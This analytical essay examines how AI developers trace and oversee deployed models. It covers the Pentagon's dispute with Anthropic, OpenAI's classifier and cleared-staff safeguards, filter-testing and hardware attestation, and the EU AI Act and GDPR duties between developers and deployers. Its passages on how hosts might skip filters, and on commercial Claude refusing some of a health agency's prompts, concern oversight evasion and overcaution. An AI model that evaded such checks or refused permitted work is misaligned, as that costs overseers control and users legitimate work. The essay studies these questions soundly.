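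Two things still limited what customers did. One was the model's training, which stays in effect wherever the model is deployed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The other was that honest customers ask for permission first. Albergotti reports that Anthropic turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement who wanted an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. It would have been much harder for Anthropic to stop a contractor that didn't ask and worked on a network Anthropic couldn't see.

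### The question after the Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation itself, but Axios couldn't confirm what Claude did (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*).

The accounts of what happened next conflict. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had used Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. In Albergotti's version, the subject came up at a regular check-in between the two companies, and the Palantir executive took it as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

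The court record contains a declaration by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, that an unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude. The record doesn't show whether the concern was about ethics, law or Claude's ability to do the job, or that Anthropic tried to stop anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports which Anthropic itself submitted to the appeals court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir. Perhaps somebody at Anthropic asked what they thought was a technical question and Palantir took it as a complaint.

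If Anthropic did ask a contractor whether its model had been used in a raid, that fits its claim that it couldn't see the prompts, because a company with the logs wouldn't need to ask.

It is harder to reconcile with statements made on Anthropic's behalf in February. An anonymous source told Axios that the company was confident the military had complied with its usage policy in all cases, and a spokesperson said it worked closely with partners to ensure compliance. That confidence could only have come from what its partners and the Pentagon told it, or from the absence of complaints. Those are reasonable grounds for trusting a customer, but they fall well short of checking all cases.

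Reading the prompts might not have helped much either. Albergotti, who thinks Claude played no meaningful role in the raid, reports that language models usually make up about 10% to 20% of a Palantir application. If the application sent Claude 40 reports about traffic near a military base to summarise, the request would look the same whether the user was planning a raid, an evacuation or a road closure.

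### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

The raid worsened an existing dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Since the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon had wanted the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that today's models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human.

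A Pentagon official told Axios that the two categories had a large grey area, and that the military couldn't negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly refuse a task. Michael also said that Anthropic had once proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to request an exception, an arrangement that would alarm a commander with minutes to act.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that customers could still use Claude for anything that wasn't directly part of a Pentagon contract.

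A four-page memo by Michael gave the reasons for banning Anthropic, including that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that its leadership had questioned the use of its technology. Anthropic's contracts with other customers require them to answer reasonable questions about what they use Claude for. In this case, asking about one use became part of the argument for a ban, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask.

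### What the courts made of the missing switch

Anthropic's inability to see or control Claude became its main defence. If it couldn't reach the model, it couldn't sabotage an operation.

In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted this. By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off and argued instead that the company might slip something harmful into a future version. Lin found nothing to support that fear and noted that many other suppliers could do the same with an update. On 27 August she struck down the designation made under the narrower law, which covers adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

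The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in that case is broader and also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The lack of an off switch didn't help Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms.

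The majority is surely right that a developer's training influences a model long after the developer stops being able to see how it is used. But as National Law Review points out, the reasoning for calling this influence a security risk could also cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or push an update. Those are ordinary ways for a supplier to keep some control.

Unlike Anthropic, the Pentagon could see how it used Claude, but it couldn't fully inspect the model. It tested new versions before using them, yet Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers told Judge Lin in July that AI models were too enormous and "opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate. If they were right, the same difficulty applies to every developer's models, including those that replaced Claude.

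Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ban remains in force for now. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). His statement leaves open whether the Pentagon still uses Claude for anything else.

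### OpenAI keeps its own checks

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic. It accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, but claims to have kept more control than Anthropic had. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes four protections:

1. The models run only in the cloud, and not on devices such as drones.
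2. OpenAI runs the safety systems around the model, including classifiers that it can update.
3. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.
4. The contract limits surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and OpenAI can terminate it if the government breaks the terms.

On 2 March OpenAI added wording that rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

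OpenAI says this setup lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his word alone is weak evidence, but there are good reasons to doubt that the four protections verify as much as OpenAI claims.

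A classifier might flag a request to "track every protester in Chicago", but it would have trouble classifying a request to match two lists of addresses, which could be part of mass surveillance or a payroll update. Staff with security clearances could find out more about the purpose, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many there are, which records they can read, or what happens if they object. If they did find a violation, secrecy rules might prevent them from telling most of their colleagues.

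The cloud-only rule is stronger, because a drone that loses its connection can't use the model. OpenAI goes further and says fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device. This seems too confident. A weapon with a working data link could presumably get its targets from a model in the cloud, so the rule excludes only some autonomous weapons.

The contract has gaps as well. One clause forbids using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so the government can't loosen the limits later by changing them. That helps only if today's rules are strict enough, which Anthropic disputed.

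Even so, if OpenAI's arrangement works as described, it is better for tracing than Anthropic's was, because OpenAI has at least some chance of noticing a breach. Anthropic had no way to notice one, although its written limits were firmer than OpenAI's.

Oddly, the Pentagon agreed to let OpenAI run and update filters on a live system after objecting to Anthropic's supposed power to interfere with operations. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, those filters could arguably count as manipulation too. The Pentagon seems to have agreed because OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, and perhaps because it trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic.

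### Who sees, who blocks and who can stop the service

The table compares the arrangements. The last row relies on OpenAI's own account.

| Arrangement | Who sees requests | Who can block one | Who can stop the service | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by Microsoft (older portal) | Deployer; Microsoft's filter, if it is on | Deployer or Microsoft | Microsoft | Deployer's logs; the developer may get usage volume |
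| Anthropic's most capable models at a host | Deployer and automated checks | Deployer, host or Anthropic, depending on the setup | Host, and Anthropic under its terms | Prompts and answers, for at least 30 days |
| Zero data retention with the developer | Deployer; developer's classifiers, briefly | Deployer or developer | Developer | Deployer's logs, and any flags the developer may keep |
| Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | Pentagon and possibly its contractors | The model itself, by refusing | Pentagon or its contractors, but not Anthropic | Risk scores that Anthropic can't read |
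| OpenAI's classified cloud | Pentagon; OpenAI's classifiers and perhaps its cleared staff | OpenAI's safety systems | Pentagon, or OpenAI by ending the contract | Classifier results and staff reports, which outsiders can't inspect |

### Letting someone else do the watching

A developer that can't see the traffic can ask whoever does see it to run the checks. Hosts and many deployers already do this, but they may not care much about the result. FoloToy used its own moderation for its teddy bear, and the bear still told testers where to find knives. A host has more to lose from a scandal, but it also earns money from each request.

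A developer can test a commercial host by opening an ordinary account there and sending prompts that the filter should catch. If the host secretly skips the filter for a random 20% of requests, the chance that at least one of 20 test prompts gets through is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The test is cheap and requires nobody's private data, but the host mustn't be able to recognise the test prompts. It wouldn't have worked for Claude Gov, because Anthropic couldn't send prompts on the Pentagon's systems.

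The monitor on Claude Gov produced risk scores, but Anthropic, which wrote the policy, couldn't read them. If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a monthly total, such as the number of prompts that scored above some threshold, Anthropic would have had some information about risky use without seeing any prompts.

Few reports on misuse from hosts to developers exist. Microsoft may tell developers how much a customer uses a model, but usage figures don't show misuse. A useful report would give the number of requests checked, the number flagged in each category and what the host did about them. The developer could compare the number checked with the usage it was paid for. If the tutoring company paid for 3 million requests and the host had checked 2.4 million, the other 600,000 would need an explanation. For a military customer, even totals might be sensitive, since a sudden rise could hint at an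 operation. Reporting quarterly, and some months late, would reduce that risk.

A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A supplier can only report incidents it knows about, so such a law would do little for a deployment like Claude Gov unless the Pentagon also had to tell the supplier about incidents.

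Independent auditors could read what the developer can't. Auditing commercial customers would mostly require money and confidentiality agreements. For classified networks, the auditors would need clearances and permission from the customer they were auditing. So far, customers have mainly checked the developer. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and tests each new model. Nothing in the California ruling indicates that anyone audited the Pentagon's use of Claude on Anthropic's behalf.

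Auditors would also have to choose carefully what to read. If 30 of 3 million requests are harmful, an auditor who reads 3,000 at random has about a 3% chance of seeing one. They would do better to read flagged requests, test the filter and interview the people who use the system. To find out, for example, whether an agency is conducting mass surveillance, they should probably start with its databases and orders.

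### Proof from the hardware

The most ambitious substitute would let the developer confirm that an agreed check ran without trusting the host and without seeing the prompts. It relies on *attestation*, in which a chip vouches for the software running on it. It could work like this:

1. The developer and the customer agree on a program that contains both the model and the check, and each computes its hash.
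2. When the program starts, the chip computes the hash again and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer verifies the signature and the hash. If they are right, it sends the key that decrypts the model.
4. The program checks each request in protected memory. Only the totals come out, and the chip signs those too.

The encrypted model can't run outside the agreed program, so nobody can use that copy without the check. Cloud companies already sell machines with this kind of chip, mostly to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company. Using these machines to prove to a developer that a misuse check took place is still only a proposal.

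Attestation would show that the check ran, but not that it worked well. If a classifier can't tell a payroll list from a surveillance list, running it on a special chip won't fix that. Attackers also sometimes find flaws in the chips.

Step 3 poses a further obstacle for a military customer. If the model can't start until the developer sends a key, the developer can refuse to send it, which would give it the kind of off switch that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. The developer could give up that power by handing over the key in advance, locked so that only the agreed program can open it. The Pentagon, which objected even to a question in its dispute with Anthropic, would still have to agree to let the totals leave its network.

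## What the law requires developers and deployers to tell each other

Even with contracts and technical checks, developers know little about some deployments, and the law could help by requiring someone to supply the missing information. The EU's AI Act of 2024, the broadest law on the subject, mostly requires developers to explain their models to the companies that build on them. Those companies have to tell developers very little about how people use what they build.

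### Who is who under the AI Act

The Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI product, whereas the company that builds the product is usually a provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, from its online edition of the Act, defines the roles:

- A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name.
- A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.
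- A *downstream provider* offers an AI system with a model built into it, either its own model or another company's.

If the tutoring company sells its app to French schools, the developer is the provider of the model, the tutoring company is a downstream provider, and each school is a deployer. A pupil who uses the tutor at home has none of these roles.

The European Commission (2025) counts access through an API as placing a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, so a developer can't avoid the Act by keeping the model on its own servers in California.

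### What developers have to document

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep two sets of documents. One is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, and includes how they trained and tested the model. The other is for downstream providers and, under the Commission's *Article 53*, must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must supply this second set proactively.

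artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set, including the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. The tutoring company could copy most of this into its lineage record. But only the AI Office's set has to include test results, so the company might not learn how often the model gives children dangerous advice unless the developer treats that as a limitation it has to explain.

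Developers that publish a model's weights and other key details under a free, open-source licence are exempt from both sets, unless the model is among the most capable.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching these duties since 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, it opened a complaints channel for downstream providers, described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A company that never received the documents it is owed can complain there, but not anonymously, which may discourage companies whose products depend on the developer.

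Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on its own service in January 2027, so companies that fine-tuned them there may never receive the documents.

### Monitoring after release

The Act adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could affect the whole EU market. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties last for the model's whole life, including while it is used by other companies' customers.

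Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. For models with systemic risk, signatories promise to monitor what happens after release. The suggested methods include incident report forms, collecting information about breaches of usage restrictions, and logging that protects privacy. Signatories also promise to make it easier for downstream providers and users to report serious incidents.

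Under the Code, a developer has two days to send the AI Office a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

A "serious incident" requires actual harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The teddy bear that told testers where to find knives probably wouldn't count, because nobody was hurt. If a pupil followed the tutor's advice and ended up in hospital, that would count, but the tutoring company would probably hear about it first. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires the tutoring company to tell the developer, and the Code binds only the developers that signed it. A developer could therefore meet every deadline and still report the incident months after it happened.

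### Stricter duties for high-risk uses

The Act does require some reports from users when an AI system is *high-risk*, a category that includes systems for evaluating what students have learned. Suppose the tutoring company adds a tool that marks final exams. Under Article 26, a school that finds a serious incident must immediately inform the tutoring company and the authorities. The school must also keep any of the tool's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. The company must also report serious incidents to the national authority. Again, none of these rules requires anyone to inform the model's developer.

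The company and the developer could agree on such reports themselves. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires them to specify in writing what information, technical access and help the company needs from the developer. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but the requirement still applies to suppliers of general-purpose models, even if they are open-source. A developer probably couldn't sign a written agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

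A school can also become a provider without intending to. Suppose the company sells its tutor only for explaining homework, but a school uses it to mark final exams. The school becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the tutor's purpose. The tutoring company must then give the school technical documentation, describe known failures and let the school test the system.

The company can avoid those duties by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn the tutor into a high-risk system. A careful company will surely include this ban in its terms. A school that ignores the ban would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

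These rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also introduced fines for companies that fail to cooperate under Article 25.

The table shows who must inform whom, using the tutoring company as the example.

| Information | From | To | Applies from |
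|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do and how to build on it | Developer | Tutoring company | August 2025; August 2027 for older models |
| Serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk | Developer | AI Office | The same dates |
| Help needed for a high-risk exam marker | Developer | Tutoring company | December 2027 |
| Serious incidents involving the exam marker | School | Tutoring company and authorities | December 2027 |
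| Ordinary misuse by pupils | No general duty | No general duty | Not applicable |

### A new reason to look for misuse

One part of the amending law, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems without adequate safeguards that could foreseeably and repeatably produce such material. A company that builds a photo editor on another developer's model is responsible for its own product, even though the developer runs the model.

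The European Union lists usage restrictions, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Providers that keep control of their systems may also need to follow up on misuse and report it, within the limits of privacy law. The law doesn't specify how the photo company and the developer should divide this work. The company would be wise to ask which filters the developer runs, and to tell the developer when one fails.

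### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes a significant effect if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

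Suppose the tutoring company fine-tunes a trillion-parameter model on 2,000 explanations of 1,000 tokens each. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Training goes through the file five times, or 10 million tokens in total. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

fine-tuning = 6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is:

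threshold = (3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations

The company has used about 0.0006% of the threshold. To reach it, the company would have to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the tutoring company can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The company would still be far below both thresholds.

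The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Cursor's Composer 2 may be one that does. Cursor said that the model's Kimi base accounts for only a quarter of the total computing power used in training. If so, the further training used about three times as much as the base, or nine times the threshold.

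If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would therefore be presumed to be a provider under the guidelines. Cursor would have to document its changes and the new training data, and could hardly do that without naming Kimi. A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

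The one-third threshold measures computing, which is a poor guide to danger. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards while using a tiny fraction of the threshold. Deployers can also make a model more capable by connecting it to tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* points out that the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk ignores computing done while a model answers, and the same is true of the one-third guideline.

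The Commission's reason for not setting a lower threshold is reasonable, because companies fine-tune so many models that a threshold low enough to catch the dangerous ones would also catch many harmless ones, such as tutoring models. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission promises to consider each case individually, so it could still pursue a small but dangerous modification. But nobody has to report such a modification merely because it weakened a model's safeguards, so the Commission might not find out about it.

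### Should the law cover everyone who modifies a model?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to address the risk from companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify models. Governments could regulate those companies directly, require the original developers to reduce the risk, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

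Direct duties could include testing a modified model for dangerous new capabilities and reporting incidents. These duties would put responsibility on whoever made the change. But the companies that modify models are numerous and varied, many are small, and some know too little about the original model to test their version properly.

Developers are fewer and richer than deployers, so a regulator can supervise them more easily. But developers can't predict every modification, and they may forbid harmless ones to protect themselves. If their safeguards fail, a regulator with powers only over developers may be unable to act against the company that caused the problem.

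Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance and some duties for developers. They would add targeted rules for companies that modify models if those companies could still make the risks unacceptable.

That order makes sense for fine-tuning on a developer's own service, where the developer can screen the training file and test the result. It works less well for downloadable models, because the developer has little control over them after publication. Direct duties seem most useful for these models, at least when companies modify very capable ones and offer them to the public. A regulator would still have trouble finding a company that modified a model secretly.

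### Customer checks in the United States

In the US, the most relevant federal proposal concerns cloud computing. Egan and Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that companies renting out computing power should identify their customers, as banks do, and should also keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

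In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks are based on an older order.

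Even if the rule had been in force, it probably would not have covered the tutoring company, which only sends questions to somebody else's model. The rule concerned services on which customers can run software of their choice. According to *Beyond Training*, extending the idea to APIs would be harder because a large training job has one identifiable customer, while API requests are numerous, small and often automated. A law could at least require identity checks for each account, which OpenAI and Anthropic already carry out voluntarily for some customers.

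Export controls have left a similar gap. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended them to the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, then abandoned that rule in May. The rule covered transfers of the weights, so a foreign customer could still have called the same model through an API. Anthropic bans Chinese-owned customers under its own policy.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. With each new model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions, which gives deployers some of the information that Article 53 guarantees in Europe. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A deployer that only uses the model doesn't have to report incidents, although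 the state must also accept reports from the public.

### Data protection pulls the other way

Tracing requires records about people, and European data protection law limits such records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

When a pupil asks a question about fractions, the tutoring company or the school is the controller, depending on their arrangement, and the developer is normally a processor. But if the developer stores the question to look for breaches of its own policy, it is arguably pursuing its own purpose. It would then be a controller for that purpose and need its own legal basis. It would also have to make sure pupils knew about the monitoring, although it has no direct contact with them.

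Under the GDPR, an organisation also generally needs a new justification to use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and it may not keep identifiable data longer than necessary. It could probably easily justify storing questions for 30 days to catch someone planning an attack, but it would find it much harder to justify following Maya from the tutor to another company's homework app for years.

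Safety identifiers reduce the problem but don't remove it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient that can't realistically identify the people behind the codes. The ruling is another reason to prefer a keyed hash to a plain one. But any names that pupils type are still personal data, whichever code the company sends.

The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so a developer can't treat its monitoring duties as permission to store everything. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still being negotiated when the amendments to the AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

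Authorities can also require companies to keep data they would otherwise delete. The AI Office can now order this when it needs the data to check compliance with the Act. It can do so for products whose maker also developed the model, such as ChatGPT, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority supervises the tutoring company instead.

Courts can require developers to keep and disclose more records. In May 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would normally have deleted, including those of ordinary API customers. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

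A deployer that had promised to delete its users' data within 30 days couldn't have kept that promise for the developer's copy. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, which gives customers worried about lawsuits another reason to ask for it.

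## What tracing costs deployers and what autonomy costs developers

A deployer that asks for zero data retention may worry that courts or thieves will read its records. It may also worry about what the developer will do after reading them, especially if the developer can block its users, veto its features or end its contract.

### Being watched and being overruled

Observation and intervention are separate, and a deployer can face either without the other, though people often describe tracing as a simple trade in which the developer learns more and the deployer has less freedom. The tutoring company could send the developer a full record of all 3 million monthly requests and still decide by itself what to teach and how to word the standing instructions. Under zero data retention, a classifier can block a pupil's question without storing any of it, and Claude could refuse a task on Pentagon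 systems that Anthropic couldn't monitor.

Observation exposes pupils' data and requires someone to create the safety identifiers, store the logs and answer questions about them. Intervention delays features, blocks users and sometimes ends a product. A developer that can read a deployer's traffic will find more to object to, so observation can lead to intervention. The deployer's freedom therefore depends mostly on how often the developer uses what it knows to reverse decisions that the contract left to the deployer.

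### How checking can discourage initiative

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies this connection inside firms. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about a subject usually approves whatever a better-informed subordinate suggests, so the subordinate has the real authority.

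In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one of several projects, and at first neither knows what any of them is worth. The agent finds out with probability *e*, at a cost in effort of *g*(*e*). The principal finds out with probability *E*. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, she approves his favourite, which gives him a private benefit *b*. Her own choice gives him only a share β of that benefit, on average. He can therefore expect:

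agent's payoff = *E* × β × *b* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *b* − *g*(*e*)

He works harder until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

(1 − *E*) × *b* = *g*′(*e*)

Here *g*′(*e*) is the cost of a little more effort. Suppose *b* is 1 and *g*(*e*) is *e*²/2. Then *g*′(*e*) is *e*, and the agent chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. If *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, his effort halves from 0.8 to 0.4, because she is then much more likely to overrule him, which would waste his work.

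This can hurt the principal as well. Suppose her favourite project is worth 1 to her and the agent's favourite is worth α. Before the cost of her own checking, she can expect:

principal's payoff = *E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α

If α is 0.5, raising *E* from 0.2 to 0.6 increases her payoff from 0.52 to 0.68. But if the two mostly agree and α is 0.9, the same change lowers her payoff from about 0.78 to 0.74. With these numbers, checking more raises her payoff only if α is below about 0.83.

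### What carries over to deployers

Suppose the tutoring company's teachers want to spend three months on a new way of teaching fractions through stories. If the developer is likely to veto it, they probably won't start. This part of the model fits deployers well. Jason Rohrer's dispute with OpenAI over customers' characters was about such a veto.

*E* is the chance that the principal knows enough to choose for herself and then does so, not a measure of how much the developer logs. A log that nobody reads leaves *E* unchanged. So does a log that the developer searches only for phishing emails, because the developer isn't using it to choose a teaching method.

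Aghion and Tirole point out that when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with tax fraud or embezzlement, more checking has the opposite effect and makes the agent behave better. How much tracing discourages honest deployers therefore depends heavily on how clear the rules are. A search for phishing should discourage only phishers, but a vague rule about "inappropriate" content for children could make the tutoring company drop a good history lesson about war.

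In the model, a busy boss can also encourage initiative. A principal with many subordinates can't study every project, so they are reassured that she will approve most of their work. Aghion and Tirole find that the firm always does best by overloading her somewhat. A developer with thousands of customers used to be overloaded in the same way, but AI systems can now read far more traffic than its staff could. Deployers then need some other reassurance, such as a developer's reputation for intervening only on important matters.

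Fear of intervention can also keep deployers quiet. If the principal has the final say, the agent gains from helping her become informed only if β is greater than *e*. An agent with an *e* of 0.8 who would get half his benefit from her choice (β = 0.5) is better off saying nothing. If he has the final say, he always gains in the basic model, because she can only make suggestions. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this second result would hold in richer models. Still, it suggests that deployers would report more misuse if their contracts listed decisions that the developer won't reverse.

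The comparison is limited because the principal in the model hires the agent and receives the project's profit, while a deployer runs its own business and can change supplier. Some developers also compete with their deployers, which the model doesn't include.

### What deployers stand to lose

Fine-tuning on a developer's service means giving the developer valuable data. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, give the example of Thomson Reuters, whose lawyers and engineers reportedly spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions to fine-tune OpenAI's models. Its competitor Harvey also fine-tuned OpenAI's models, so both companies relied on OpenAI to keep their data separate.

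A developer could also learn from ordinary request logs which of the tutor's features pupils use most, which would help if it wanted to sell its own tutor. Customers seem to care whether such data is kept. Programmers liked the coding tool Cursor partly for its zero-data-retention arrangements, according to *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (The Indian Express, 2026).

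A supplier that is also a rival can cut off a deployer's access as well as read its data. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the Claude access it sold to Windsurf, a coding-tool start-up. According to Windsurf's account in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), from Cognition, which later bought the company, Windsurf got less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all its direct capacity for three Claude models, although it had been willing to pay. Other hosts couldn't supply enough in time, so Windsurf stopped offering the models to free users unless they brought their own API key, and discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

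Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said. He also mentioned limited computing capacity. But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent.

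The shortage may well have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf. The American Bazaar (2025) reported that the rival coding tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 at its launch, while Windsurf didn't. Anthropic had also launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, that February. Kaplan's main reason fits the timing, since Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 by 16 July, after the OpenAI deal collapsed.

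Anthropic's decision is understandable, because few companies would want to supply a product that their biggest rival is about to own. But neither side suggested that Windsurf or its users had broken a rule. Anthropic objected to Windsurf's expected owner, so even perfect compliance wouldn't have protected Windsurf.

### Cursor's second chance

A similar dispute a year later ended better for the deployer. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, the longest notice its contract allowed. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted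 in court that xAI trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic. Anthropic, which had dropped Windsurf the year before, said it would keep adding capacity for Claude in Cursor.

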